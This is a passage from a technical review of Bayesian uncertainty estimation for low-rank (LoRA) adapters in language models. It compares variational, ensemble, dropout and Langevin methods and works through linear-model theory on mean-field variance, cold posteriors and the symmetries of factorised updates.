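Their method, ScalaBL, learns a mean and a standard deviation for each entry of s using the same reparameterised steps. Training also updates A and B, which are not random. A rank-8 adapter therefore has eight random numbers per weight matrix, regardless of the matrix's size. For a 7-billion-weight model, ScalaBL needs about 1,000 extra parameters, while BLoB needs more than a million. With so few extra parameters, Samplawski and colleagues were able to fine-tune a model with 32 billion weights.

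The adapter is a sum of r components, each the product of a column bⱼ of B, the number sⱼ and a row aⱼ of A. If sⱼ has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a typical draw scales the whole component up or down by about 20% without changing its direction. When every aⱼx is near zero for an input x, the layer's adapter adds almost no variance, however unfamiliar the input is. In BLoB, by contrast, noise in the entries of A gives Ax some variance for every nonzero input.

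The meaning of β also depends on how the code scales the likelihood. ScalaBL's training algorithm averages the log-likelihood over the batch, so the ordinary variational objective corresponds to β = 1/n, which is about 0.0016 with 640 training examples. Setting β to 0.01 would give about six times the ordinary weight and so widen the Gaussian, even though 0.01 is far below 1.

### Variances from the optimiser in IVON-LoRA

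Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, give independent Gaussians to the entries of both A and B, which makes 65,536 random weights for the same matrix. They obtain the variances from IVON, an optimiser that replaces the standard AdamW. AdamW keeps a running average of squared gradients to set the step size for each weight. IVON instead keeps a running estimate h of the loss curvature, which it gets from gradients at randomly perturbed weights. On average, gε/σ equals the curvature, so the noise that the variational objective requires also provides the estimate. The variance of each weight is then

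v = 1 / (λ(h + δ)),

where δ is the weight decay and λ acts as the number of training examples. With λ = n and δ = 1/(nσₚ²), this is the balance derived above. Cong and colleagues find that one draw per step works well, at nearly the same cost as AdamW.

Setting λ above n gives a colder posterior. If δ stays fixed, a tenfold increase in λ divides every variance by ten, even for weights with no curvature, because the implied prior also narrows. Users can also change λ after training to rescale the posterior's width without retraining.

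Cong and colleagues then set to zero the 10% of weights in each adapter matrix with the largest variances. They find that this improves calibration and maintains or improves accuracy. But the data determine these weights least, and a posterior would keep their spread, so the predictions come from a narrower distribution over the weights than the one IVON fitted.

### Other families of distributions

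*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) allows dependence among the entries of each adapter matrix by introducing a small random matrix U for A and another for B. Given U, the matrix A is Gaussian with mean TᵣUT꜀, where Tᵣ and T꜀ come from learned covariance factors. A change in one entry of U can therefore move many entries of A together. The method produces U by passing a Gaussian sample through a normalising flow, a learned invertible function, so the distribution of U need not be Gaussian. With 8 × 8 matrices, U has 64 entries for A and 64 for B, and the method adds Gaussian noise to each of the 65,536 adapter entries.

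A single learned number scales that noise relative to the prior's noise. At full KL weight, reducing this number from 1 to 0.9 adds 679 to the objective for one 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, more than the total NLL from guessing on 640 two-choice questions. Lin and colleagues also train with label smoothing, which lowers the target probability of the correct answer. This reduces confidence by itself, and the first term of their objective is then no longer the log-likelihood of the training answers.

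Dubovik, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces*, instead reduce the number of random weights so that they can use a richer covariance. In the notation used here, their update is BRA, where R is an r × r matrix. In the default version they compute B and A from the pretrained weights, freeze them and train only R, which has 64 entries at rank 8. They then fit a Gaussian to R with SWAG or a Laplace approximation. The SWAG covariance spans all the adapted layers, so it can represent dependence between layers in a few directions. They found that two such directions were often enough for good results, and that random choices of B and A generally did much worse than those computed from the pretrained weights. Their posterior assigns no uncertainty to changes outside the chosen subspace.

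Masks over rank components are simpler still. In *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) multiply each component by a number zⱼ that is either 0 or 1, and learn the probability pⱼ that it is 1. During training they replace zⱼ with a smooth approximation so that they can compute gradients. A rank-8 adapter then has 2⁸ = 256 possible versions of each weight matrix. The variance of zⱼ is pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), so a component that is certain to be present has no variance, and this family of posteriors cannot represent a component that is clearly useful but of uncertain size.

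BayesLoRA, the method of Doyle and colleagues, adds Gaussian noise to every entry of A and B but learns only one noise level αⱼ for each component. An entry with mean μ has variance αⱼμ². The method removes a component once log αⱼ reaches 4, when the variance is about 55 times the squared mean. An entry with a mean of zero has no variance, whereas in a posterior, an entry unconstrained by the data would keep its full prior variance.

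The table gives the number of random quantities for one 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix at rank 8 and the dependencies each family can represent in the update to that matrix.

| Method | Random quantities | Dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| BLoB | 32,768 | Between entries in the same column |
| ScalaBL | 8 | All entries of a component scale together |
| IVON-LoRA | 65,536 | Between entries that share a row of B or a column of A |
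| Bayesian-LoRA | 128, plus noise on 65,536 entries | Also within A and within B, including non-Gaussian ones |
| Projected subspace | 64 | Between entries of R, and partly between layers |
| Rank masks | 8, each 0 or 1 | All entries of a component switch on or off together |
| BayesLoRA | 65,536, with 8 noise levels | Same as IVON-LoRA |

Only the projected-subspace method represents any dependence between layers.

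All of these methods use one distribution over the weights for every question. *BaLoRA* (Coscia, Löwe and Welling, 2026) instead makes the adapter's noise depend on the input. This may produce useful uncertainty estimates, but the noisy adapters cannot all be draws from one posterior over fixed weights, because p(θ | D) does not change with the test question.

### Ensembles of separately trained adapters

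An adapter ensemble repeats fine-tuning with different random seeds, which change the starting values of A and the order of the data, then averages the members' predictions. Such an ensemble samples from the true posterior only in special cases, although Samplawski and colleagues write in their benchmark, Bayesian Adaptation Gym, that it does so "in principle".

If a model has one weight and its loss has a single lowest point, every run that converges ends at that point. The ensemble then has no spread, however many members it has, even though the posterior has a positive width. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) makes the same point about neural networks, where even an infinite ensemble does not converge to the posterior because its members sit at local peaks. When there are several peaks, the share of members at each depends on where training starts and how the optimiser moves.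 If two peaks have equal height and one is ten times as wide, the posterior puts ten times as much probability on the wide peak, but runs may reach the two equally often.

*Uncertainty Quantification in Scientific Machine Learning* (2022) notes that ensemble members can be samples from the posterior when the model is linear. This holds, for example, if the starting weights are drawn from the prior, the data have no noise and training uses no weight penalty. Gradient descent then changes the weights only in directions that the data constrain and keeps their random starting values in the other directions. With a weight penalty, all the runs converge to the same point. Adapters do not meet these conditions, since the model is nonlinear and B starts at zero in every run.

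Balabanov and Linander give adapter ensembles a variational interpretation, drawing on an idea that *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) also sets out. They take q to be a mixture of very narrow peaks, one per member, whose widths are assumed rather than determined by the data. The variational objective then reduces to a sum of the members' ordinary training losses, each with a penalty on the squared entries of BA. Each loss involves only one member, so the sum can be just as low when all the members are identical. *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) notes that adding members has limited benefit because no constraint keeps them apart.

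*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) argues that ensembles approximate model averaging well. A Gaussian around one solution covers a single region of good weights, while separate training runs can reach several regions that give different predictions. Ensembles can therefore approximate the averaged prediction better than a single Gaussian does, even if they get the spread within each region wrong.

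Better NLL is also weak evidence that an ensemble resembles the posterior. Because −log p is convex, the NLL of an averaged prediction is never higher than the average of the members' NLLs, whatever distribution over the weights the members are drawn from. If two members give the correct answer probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, their average NLL is 0.916, while the averaged probability of 0.5 has an NLL of 0.693.

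The result also depends on whether the ensemble averages probabilities or logits. The ensemble that Wang and colleagues compared with BLoB has three members and averages their logits. If two members assign "yes" probabilities of 0.99 and 0.5, averaging the probabilities gives 0.75, but averaging the logits gives 0.91. Confident members therefore influence their baseline more than they would under model averaging, which averages probabilities.

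### Dropout at test time

Dropout sets a random fraction p of a layer's inputs to zero at each training step and scales up the rest to compensate. It is normally turned off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the model several times with different masks and averages the predictions. This method needs only one trained adapter. Wang and colleagues use ten passes with p = 0.1.

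One can interpret the random masks as a variational distribution over weights, but here the user chooses its width. With p = 0.1, a weight w becomes 0 with probability 0.1 and w/0.9 otherwise, so its standard deviation is one third of |w|. This ratio is the same whether the model is trained on 640 examples or 10,000. A weight of zero has no spread, even if the data provide no information about it. Zhang and colleagues instead learn the mask probabilities and apply the masks to whole components.

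### Langevin sampling

Langevin sampling adds noise to gradient descent in an amount that makes the weights wander over the posterior instead of settling at its peak. Let V(θ) = −log p(D | θ) − log p(θ), the negative log posterior up to a constant. Each step is

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇V(θₖ) + √(2η) Zₖ,

where η is the step size and Zₖ is standard Gaussian noise. For a single weight with V = aθ²/2, the posterior variance is 1/a and the sampler's long-run variance is 1/(a(1 − ηa/2)). With a = 100, the exact variance is 0.01, while the sampler gives 0.0105 at η = 0.001 and 0.01005 at η = 0.0001. The error disappears as the steps get smaller. Under plain SGD, by contrast, SWAG's spread shrinks towards zero as the steps do.

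In a large model, the sampler may still take extremely long to move between separate peaks of the posterior, and gradients from small batches add their own noise. Sahin, Kaya and colleagues (2026) address the gradient noise in *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise*. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, they found that the errors in batch gradients were occasionally very large and grew with distance from the final adapter.

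### RA-LMC in theory and on language models

Robust adaptive Langevin Monte Carlo (RA-LMC) changes the standard Langevin step in two ways. First, it replaces the average gradient with a robust estimate computed from four gradients. It takes the geometric median of three of them, which is the point with the smallest total distance to the three, and adds the difference between the fourth gradient and this median, shortened if its length exceeds a limit. Second, it takes shorter steps where the gradient or its noise is large.

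Sahin and colleagues prove that this sampler can approach its target distribution π even if the gradient noise has infinite variance. They measure error by the relative Fisher information, the average of ‖∇log μ − ∇log π‖² over μ, where μ is the distribution of the sampler's position at a random time during the run. They note that this error can be small even when the proportions between separate peaks are wrong, because it compares only the slopes of the log densities. If π has two distant peaks with half the probability each and the sampler stays in one, μ is twice π throughout that peak, so the slopes agree there and the error is almost zero.

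The bound on the number of steps also grows faster than the cube of the number of weights. For 6 million weights, the cube is about 2 × 10²⁰. The bound is an upper limit, so a sampler may need far fewer steps, but the theorem gives no guarantee for a run of ordinary length.

The version that Sahin and colleagues run on language models is a different algorithm. The theoretical step size depends on properties of the loss and its noise that are hard to determine for a large model, so they pass the robust gradient to AdamW for 5,000 updates and add Gaussian noise after each:

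θₖ₊₁ = AdamW(θₖ, ĝₖ; ηₖ) + γ√(2ηₖ) Zₖ.

AdamW rescales the gradient separately for each weight and carries over momentum from earlier steps, but the added noise has the same scale for every weight. This breaks the balance between gradient and noise that Langevin sampling relies on, so the theorem does not apply.

The noise is also extremely small. Sahin and colleagues chose γ on validation data, settling on 3 × 10⁻⁶ for OpenBookQA, a set of science questions with 4,957 training examples. With plain gradient steps on the average loss, sampling from the posterior would require γ = 1/√n, or 0.014. The learning rate rises to 10⁻⁴ and then falls linearly, so if all the added noise accumulated over the run, its standard deviation would be about 2 × 10⁻⁶ per weight. A single AdamW step at the peak learning rate can move a weight by about 10⁻⁴, about 50 times as far. For SLAKE, a medical image dataset,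 γ is 100 times larger, but the accumulated noise would still amount to only about two such steps.

The method takes the final adapter from each of ten independent runs and averages their predicted probabilities at test time. With so little added noise, the adapters must differ mainly because of their random seeds, as in an ordinary ensemble. The method may still predict well, because the robust gradients can improve each adapter.

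The reported runs also use no explicit prior. Multiplying B by a nonzero constant and dividing A by the same constant leaves BA unchanged, so the likelihood stays constant along paths that extend to infinity. Without a prior, the integral of the likelihood over all adapters is infinite, so there is no posterior to sample. Sahin and colleagues tried adding a Gaussian prior and saw no meaningful difference in performance.

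## What exact linear models show about variance that is too small or too large

BLoB and IVON-LoRA fit mean-field approximations, which are Gaussians that treat the weights as independent. These fits are usually criticized for being too narrow. We can check this in linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, where the exact posterior has a closed form. The mean-field fit does underestimate the variance of the weights, but Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) proved in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that it overestimates the average variance of predictions on the training inputs.

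### Why the weights get too little variance

Let the exact posterior be a Gaussian with covariance Σ, and let the fit have a separate variance vₚ for each of P weights. Minimising KL(q ‖ posterior) makes the fitted means equal to the exact ones. The part of the KL that depends on vₚ is

½ [vₚ (Σ⁻¹)ₚₚ − log vₚ].

The first term grows when the fit puts mass where the posterior has little, and the second grows when the fit becomes very narrow. Setting the derivative to zero gives

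vₚ = 1 / (Σ⁻¹)ₚₚ.

For a Gaussian, vₚ is the variance weight p would have if all the other weights were known. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, use this to give a short proof that vₚ never exceeds the exact variance Σₚₚ. By the law of total variance, Σₚₚ is the conditional variance plus the variance of weight p's expected value given the other weights. The fit leaves out the second term, which is zero only when weight p is uncorrelated with the rest.

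The result depends on the posterior being Gaussian. Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, also tried non-Gaussian posteriors from the Bayesian literature and found that the approximation's variances were still too small on average, but not for every variable.

### Two correlated weights

Suppose a model predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ and every training example has x₁ = x₂. The data then constrain θ₁ + θ₂ but contain no information about θ₁ − θ₂. With a prior variance of 1.9 for each weight and a suitable amount of data, each weight has a posterior variance of 1 and their correlation is −0.9. Both diagonal entries of Σ⁻¹ are 1/0.19, so each fitted variance is 0.19, compared with the exact value of 1.

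The variance of the prediction for an input x is xᵀΣx under the exact posterior. Under the fit, it is 0.19 for every input of length one.

| Input | Exact variance | Fitted variance | Fitted / exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1)/√2, where the data lie | 0.1 | 0.19 | 1.9 |
| (1, −1)/√2, where there are no data | 1.9 | 0.19 | 0.1 |
| (1, 0), which uses only the first weight | 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The fit is underdispersed in the weights. Its predictions are overdispersed for inputs like the training data and ten times too narrow for inputs orthogonal to that data. The ratios in the first two rows average exactly 1.

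Correcting the variance of each weight would worsen the predictions on familiar inputs. A Gaussian with independent weights and the correct variances of 1 would have a predictive variance of 1 in every direction, which is ten times too large along the data. Margossian and colleagues prove that such conflicts are unavoidable when the weights are correlated. A fit with independent weights can then match at most one of three quantities: the variances of the weights, the diagonal of Σ⁻¹, or the determinant of Σ, which measures the posterior's overall volume.

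A score designed to detect missing variance can also fail to detect excess variance. *Partially factorized variational inference for high-dimensional mixed models* (2023) defines one such score as the lowest ratio of fitted to exact variance over all directions. The score is 0.1 in this example, and it would be 0.1 whether the fitted variance along the data was correct or far too large.

### Too much variance on the training inputs

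Odgers and colleagues generalise the example to any number of weights. Let u₁, …, u_P be the principal axes of the exact posterior and δ₁, …, δ_P its variances along them. Their harmonic-mean lemma rewrites the fitted variance as

1/vₚ = Σⱼ wₚⱼ / δⱼ,

where wₚⱼ is the squared cosine of the angle between the axis of weight p and uⱼ. For each weight these cosines sum to 1, so vₚ is a weighted harmonic mean of the exact variances, while Σₚₚ is their arithmetic mean with the same weighting. In the two-weight case, the harmonic mean of 0.1 and 1.9 is 0.19 and the arithmetic mean is 1.

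A harmonic mean is never above the arithmetic mean, which is another proof that the weights get too little variance. But it is also never below the smallest value being averaged, so the fit cannot be too narrow in the direction where the exact posterior is narrowest. If every weight has the same prior variance, the training inputs vary most in that direction.

A fit that is too narrow along many principal axes of Σ must be too wide along others, because the ratios of fitted to exact variance along these axes always average 1. To see this, let V be the diagonal matrix of fitted variances. Since vₚ(Σ⁻¹)ₚₚ = 1 for every weight, the trace of Σ⁻¹V is P, the number of weights. Computing the same trace along the principal axes gives the sum of the P ratios, so their average is 1.

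The main theorem concerns the average over the training inputs. Write N for their number, s² for the noise variance and 1/λ for the prior variance of each weight. The average predictive variance is

- (s²/N)(P − λ tr Σ) under the exact posterior, and
- (s²/N)(P − λ tr V) under the fit.

The trace of V never exceeds that of Σ, so the fit has at least as much predictive variance on average. The excess, (s²λ/N)(tr Σ − tr V), is proportional to the variance missing from the weights.

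Odgers and colleagues describe this as a result about test points from the training distribution, but the proof covers only the training inputs, or inputs with the same covariance. Training inputs and new inputs can give very different results when a model has more weights than examples. Take 1,000 weights with prior variance 1, noise variance 1, and 100 training inputs whose entries are each +1 or −1 at random. The fit gives every weight a variance of 1/101, so its predictive variance is 9.9 for any such input. The exact variance averages about 1 on the training inputs, so the fit's variance is about ten times too large there. A new input drawn the same way points mostly in directions that the 100 examples do not cover, so the exact variance averages about 900 and the fit's variance is about 90 times too small.

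An input is familiar here if it lies in directions that the training inputs cover. New inputs from the training distribution are familiar when the data are concentrated near a few directions, as in the experiments of Odgers and colleagues.

### A fit that learns nothing from the data

The overestimate is most severe when many weights share one well-determined direction. Suppose all the training inputs lie along (1, …, 1). The exact posterior then has a small variance δ in that direction and the prior variance 1/λ in the other P − 1. The data direction has a squared cosine of 1/P with each weight's axis, so every fitted variance is

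v = 1 / (1/(Pδ) + λ(P − 1)/P).

With δ = 0.1 and a prior variance of 1.9, the fitted variance v is 0.19 for two weights and 1.87 for 1,024. In the larger model, v is almost 19 times too large along the data and only 2% too small in each of the other 1,023 directions. As the number of weights P grows, v approaches the prior variance, so in the limit the data have no effect on it.

This limit requires δ to stay fixed, so the entries of the inputs must shrink as P grows. If the entries stay the same size, the data determine the shared direction more and more precisely, and v settles below the prior variance. The data then do affect the fit, but the ratio of fitted to exact variance along the data still grows roughly in proportion to P.

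### Cold and warm posteriors

One remedy for excess variance is to sharpen the posterior with a temperature T:

p_T(θ | D) ∝ [p(D | θ) p(θ)]^(1/T).

A temperature T below 1 gives a cold posterior, and a T above 1 gives a warm one. If the posterior is Gaussian, T multiplies every variance and leaves the means unchanged, and it does the same to the mean-field fit. When the aim is to match exact predictions, Odgers and colleagues prefer this form of tempering to a reduced KL weight, which also moves the means.

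In the two-weight example, T = 0.1/0.19 = 0.53 gives the correct predictive variance for inputs along the data direction. For inputs along (1, −1), the correct temperature is 10, so T = 0.53 makes the variance 19 times too small. No single temperature is correct for both directions.

Odgers and colleagues tested this with data along one diagonal direction, averaging over 10,000 repetitions. With two weights, the fit at T = 1 was close to the exact posterior, and cooling improved NLL slightly. With 1,024 weights, the fit at T = 1 did far worse than the point estimate. The best temperature was much lower, and cooling too much was far less harmful than cooling too little. On test inputs at right angles to the training data, warming improved NLL with two weights, while the best temperature with 1,024 was close to 1, as the 2% shortfall would suggest.

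They also used real regression datasets from the public UCI repository. They passed the inputs through 500 bump-shaped functions with random centres and fitted a linear model to the outputs, so they could still compute the exact posterior. To create unfamiliar inputs, they sorted the examples by one feature and set aside part of the range. Over 15 random splits, they looked for the temperature at which the fit's predictions best matched the exact ones, using several measures of distance. The best temperature was below 1 for training inputs and ordinary held-out inputs on every dataset. It was always higher for unfamiliar inputs, and often above 1. The theorem does not guarantee that ordinary held-out inputs will behave like training inputs, so it is useful evidence that they did here.

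The target in the UCI experiments was the exact posterior, which does not always predict well on unfamiliar inputs. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) studied image classifiers using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), an accurate but very computationally intensive way to sample a posterior. On heavily pixelated images, one network was 44% accurate with model averaging and 69% accurate with a point estimate, although averaging was more than five percentage points better on clean images.

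They trace the failure to weights that the training data leave undetermined. In a set of handwritten digits, for example, the corner pixels are always black, so their weights don't affect the training outputs and keep their prior distribution. If noise brightens those pixels in a test image, the network multiplies them by weights drawn at random from the prior. The point estimate sets these weights to zero, so it ignores the noise. In linear regression, random weights centred on zero would widen the prediction without moving its mean, but in a nonlinear network they can also move the mean. On unfamiliar inputs, a warm temperature can therefore bring a mean-field fit closer to the exact posterior while making its predictions worse.

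### Other explanations for the cold posterior effect

Researchers had observed before this analysis that cold posteriors often predict better. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) named this the cold posterior effect in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and a text classifier on IMDB film reviews. Accuracy and NLL on the images improved markedly at temperatures below 0.1, and the text classifier did best between about 0.01 and 0.2. Many earlier papers had used low temperatures or low KL weights, with weights from 1/2 down to 10⁻⁵, often without comment.

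Mean-field error cannot explain these results because Wenzel and colleagues sampled the posterior without assuming independent weights. They also checked for sampling error and found little. When they generated artificial data from the prior and the model, T = 1 was best, as theory predicts. This suggests that the prior or the likelihood was wrong for the real data. However, changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect, and the effect grew with network size.

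One possible cause of the effect is data augmentation, which trains on shifted and mirrored copies of each image. The copies add information, but the usual likelihood still counts each image once, so the posterior is wider than it should be. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) reports that the effect disappeared without augmentation. It also reports that, with HMC, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and NLL on IMDB, where Wenzel and colleagues had found a strong effect. Augmentation cannot explain that disagreement, because Wenzel and colleagues say they used it only for images. The disagreement may come from the priors for the text classifier, which had different variances in the two studies (1/40 and 1).

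Another possible cause of the cold posterior effect is the way people build benchmark datasets. *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* argues that the standard likelihood is wrong for carefully curated images. If curators keep only images with clear labels, each label is stronger evidence than the likelihood assumes, and sharpening the posterior partly corrects for this. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with each of the three factors in its title separately, so the effect need not have a single cause. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) adds that a wrong prior or likelihood produces the effect only if the resulting posterior underfits. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) concluded that the effect was still not fully explained.

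Odgers and colleagues add another cause, which operates even when the prior and likelihood are correct and there is no augmentation. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) report the most relevant test on neural networks in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*. They trained image classifiers without augmentation, using seven approximation methods, four families of prior and temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. The two mean-field methods, including IVON, showed a strong cold posterior effect, while methods that approximate the posterior with a set of separate networks showed a weak one. The prior family made little difference.

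We would expect this pattern if independent weights were an important cause, but it doesn't show that they were. A handful of separate networks may have little spread for a temperature to reduce, whatever the posterior looks like. Cheng and colleagues' Laplace approximation keeps only the diagonal of the curvature matrix, which in a linear model gives exactly the mean-field variances, yet its response to temperature was mixed. The mean-field methods were also the weakest overall even at their best temperatures, so excess variance was probably not their only problem.

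### From linear regression to adapters

Part of the theory carries over if one treats the network as linear near the trained adapter, as Laplace-LoRA does. For a yes/no question, the derivatives of the logit with respect to the weights replace the input x. The proof then works almost unchanged for the variance of the logit, if the average over training questions weights each one by p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of "yes". It also works if the fit ignores correlations only between blocks of weights. Laplace-LoRA ignores correlations between layers, so this step alone would give it more logit variance on its training questions than a Laplace approximation that kept them. Its Kronecker factors and compression add other errors.

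For adapters trained by variational inference, several assumptions of the theorem fail:

- **Linearity.** The effect of a change in A depends on B, and the effect of a change in B depends on A, so the joint posterior over both matrices is not Gaussian. BLoB avoids this particular problem by keeping B fixed in each draw, but the later layers of the network are still nonlinear.
- **Gaussian noise.** With softmax outputs, the curvature of the likelihood changes with the model's confidence, so cooling can move the centre of the fit as well as narrow it. Extra logit variance also pulls the averaged probability towards one half, so if the point estimate is overconfident, the excess could improve calibration by accident.
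- **A known prior.** *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (2026) notes that the true prior for an adapter is unknown. A prior precision or KL weight tuned on validation questions can offset an error in either direction.

An adapter has so many weights that the training questions leave most directions in the weight space undetermined. If the derivatives for a new question lie mainly in those directions, the question is unfamiliar in the sense of the theorem, even if it comes from the same dataset, and the independent fit would tend to be too narrow. If pretraining has instead left the model with a few directions that matter for every question in the task, the fit would tend to be too wide. We cannot tell from linear theory alone which case applies to a given adapter.

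In one example with neural networks, Odgers and colleagues used IVON, the optimiser behind IVON-LoRA, to train two networks on points from a one-dimensional sine curve. Both had two hidden layers, with 16 units per layer in one network and 512 in the other. The means of both fitted the data reasonably well, but the larger network had much wider credible intervals where the data lay. This matches the linear result that adding weights without adding data inflates the variance on familiar inputs. But they did not compute the exact posterior for either network, and a larger network with the same kind of prior could have a wider exact posterior too. They call the evidence preliminary, and it does not involve a pretrained model or a low-rank adapter.

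## How the low-rank factorisation and the prior shape the posterior

An adapter's posterior is not Gaussian, even if the network responds linearly to the update BA, because BA is the product of two unknown matrices. Many pairs of matrices have the same product, so they fit the training data equally well. The prior determines how far the posterior spreads over those pairs.

### Many pairs of matrices, one update

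For any invertible r × r matrix G, replacing A with GA and B with BG⁻¹ leaves the update unchanged, since BG⁻¹GA = BA. At rank 8, G has 64 entries, so each trained adapter normally belongs to a 64-dimensional family of adapters with identical predictions. *GPart* (2026), which proposes a parameterisation without this redundancy, points out that any quantity that varies within the family is a property of the representation. The norm of a row of A is one such quantity.

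The smallest case is a model with two weights, a and b, that predicts their product. Suppose 50 observations with noise variance 1 have a mean of 1. The likelihood is then equally high at (1, 1), (2, 1/2), (10, 1/10) and every other point on the curve ab = 1, so the negative log-likelihood has a valley whose floor is this curve.

At (1, 1), the product has a derivative of 1 with respect to each weight, so the likelihood is curved along (1, 1) and has no curvature along (1, −1). But a step of t along (1, −1) changes the product to

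(1 + t)(1 − t) = 1 − t².

The flat direction is only tangent to the valley floor, so a straight step along it eventually leaves the valley floor. The product is still 0.99 at t = 0.1, but it falls to 0 at t = 1.

A Laplace approximation at (1, 1) with prior precision 1 gives t a variance of 0.5, all of it from the prior. If we sample a and b from this Gaussian, their product has a mean of 0.505 and a standard deviation of 0.72. The data determine the product much more precisely, with a standard error of 0.14. A linearised prediction replaces ab with 1 + (a − 1) + (b − 1), which does not change along (1, −1). Its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 0.14, close to the exact posterior's.

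Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, use this argument to explain why sampling a network's weights from a Laplace approximation fits even the training data badly, while the cruder linearised prediction does not have this problem. In their small networks, the sampled version improved as they added training data, because more data leaves fewer flat directions. They also replaced the single Gaussian draw with a random walk that follows the valley by recomputing the curvature at every step, which consistently improved the fit. The linearised prediction corresponds to taking only one step of this walk.

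Even after linearisation, the posterior still depends on which pair of factors training finds. Where the prior sets the width, multiplying B by 10 and dividing A by 10, as in the TFB example, raises the logit variance due to A by a factor of 100 and lowers the variance due to B by the same factor, although the fitted model is the same. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) notes that this dependence can make Laplace approximations unstable in practice. TFB corrects for it before adding noise, but Laplace-LoRA does not.

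### What the prior does to the valley

A Gaussian prior centred on zero favours small weights. On the curve ab = 1, the prior is highest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and makes points such as (10, 1/10) very improbable. The exact posterior is therefore concentrated on two arcs, one with a and b both positive and one with both negative.

De, Salehi and Gorodetsky (2020) proved in *Efficient MCMC Sampling for Bayesian Matrix Factorization by Breaking Posterior Symmetries* that, under a zero-centred prior with equal variances, the posterior density stays constant only when G is a rotation or reflection. Their model fills in missing entries of a matrix, but the result also applies to adapters because an adapter's likelihood depends only on BA too. At rank 8, G has 64 dimensions. The posterior is exactly flat along 28 of them, and only the prior limits its spread along the other 36.

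Changing the sign of both matrices is one of these symmetries, so the exact posterior means of A and B are zero for any dataset. A Gaussian around one trained adapter covers a small part of the posterior, but this may not harm its predictions, because the symmetric copies all predict the same thing. Comparisons with the exact posterior should therefore use the update or the predictions instead of the individual weights.

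Variational methods that treat A and B as independent have another problem. In the scalar case, let a and b have means μₐ and μ_b and variances vₐ and v_b. For an observation y, the expected squared error is

(y − μₐμ_b)² + μₐ²v_b + μ_b²vₐ + vₐv_b.

The middle terms penalise large means, so the fit shrinks the product towards zero. Nakajima and Sugiyama showed in *Implicit Regularization in Variational Bayesian Matrix Factorization* that this happens even with a non-informative prior, and that MAP estimation has no such effect. IVON-LoRA makes both matrices random and independent, so its centre may shrink in the same way. BLoB avoids this by keeping B deterministic.

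One remedy is to choose a parameterisation with less redundancy. In *Calibrated Adaptation*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) write the update as UΣVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length one and Σ is diagonal. They put a prior on each of the three and fit a Laplace approximation that respects the constraints. They also argue that fitting an unconstrained Gaussian and then projecting its samples back onto the constraints adds spurious variance. Their measurements support this: the average divergence from a reference distribution was 6.8 for the projected version and 3.7 for theirs. But the reference has the same mathematical form as their prior and is not the exact posterior. Their theorem about spurious variance does not apply to Laplace-LoRA, which has no such projection.

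### Singular models and the learning coefficient

In a regular statistical model, one setting of the weights gives the true distribution, and the model's error grows quadratically in every direction away from it. A model without this property is singular. One example is a model that depends on two weights, a and b, only through their product. When the true product is 1, the best weights lie along a curve, which a change of coordinates can straighten by using one coordinate for the product and another for the position along the curve. When the true product is 0, this is impossible, because the best weights form two lines, a = 0 and b = 0, that cross at the origin.

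Both derivatives of the product are zero at the crossing. A Laplace approximation there returns the prior, and a linearised prediction has no variance, although 50 observations cannot determine the product exactly. Adapters have similar crossings wherever the correct update has rank below r, including when no update is needed.

The learning coefficient, or real log canonical threshold, measures how much of the weight space lies close to the best fit. Let K(w) be the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model with weights w. As ε shrinks, the prior probability that K(w) is below ε falls roughly in proportion to ε^c, where c is the learning coefficient. In a regular model with k weights, this region is an ellipsoid with radii proportional to √ε, so c = k/2. In the scalar example, it is a band of width proportional to √ε along a curve, so c is 1/2 instead of 1. If the true product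 is 0, the curve becomes two crossing lines. Then c is still 1/2, but the prior probability gains a factor of log(1/ε).

For large n, the expected error of the exact Bayesian prediction, measured by KL divergence, is about c/n. The two-weight model's error therefore falls as fast as that of a regular model with one weight. The negative log of the marginal likelihood (the likelihood averaged over the prior) contains a complexity penalty of about c log n, in which the coefficient c replaces half the number of weights.

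### How the pretrained network changes the coefficient

Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026), in *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, derive the coefficient for an adapter on one layer. They treat the network's output as linear in the update. For a question x, let h(x) be the input to the adapted layer and g(x) the derivative of the network's output with respect to the layer's output. The update then changes the network's output by

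g(x)ᵀ BA h(x).

The pretrained network fixes h and g. If a change to the weight matrix doesn't affect the output for any question, the data cannot reveal it. Ferry and colleagues use a forward–backward covariance to summarise which changes the data can reveal. This is the average of vvᵀ over questions x, where v is g(x)h(x)ᵀ flattened into a vector.

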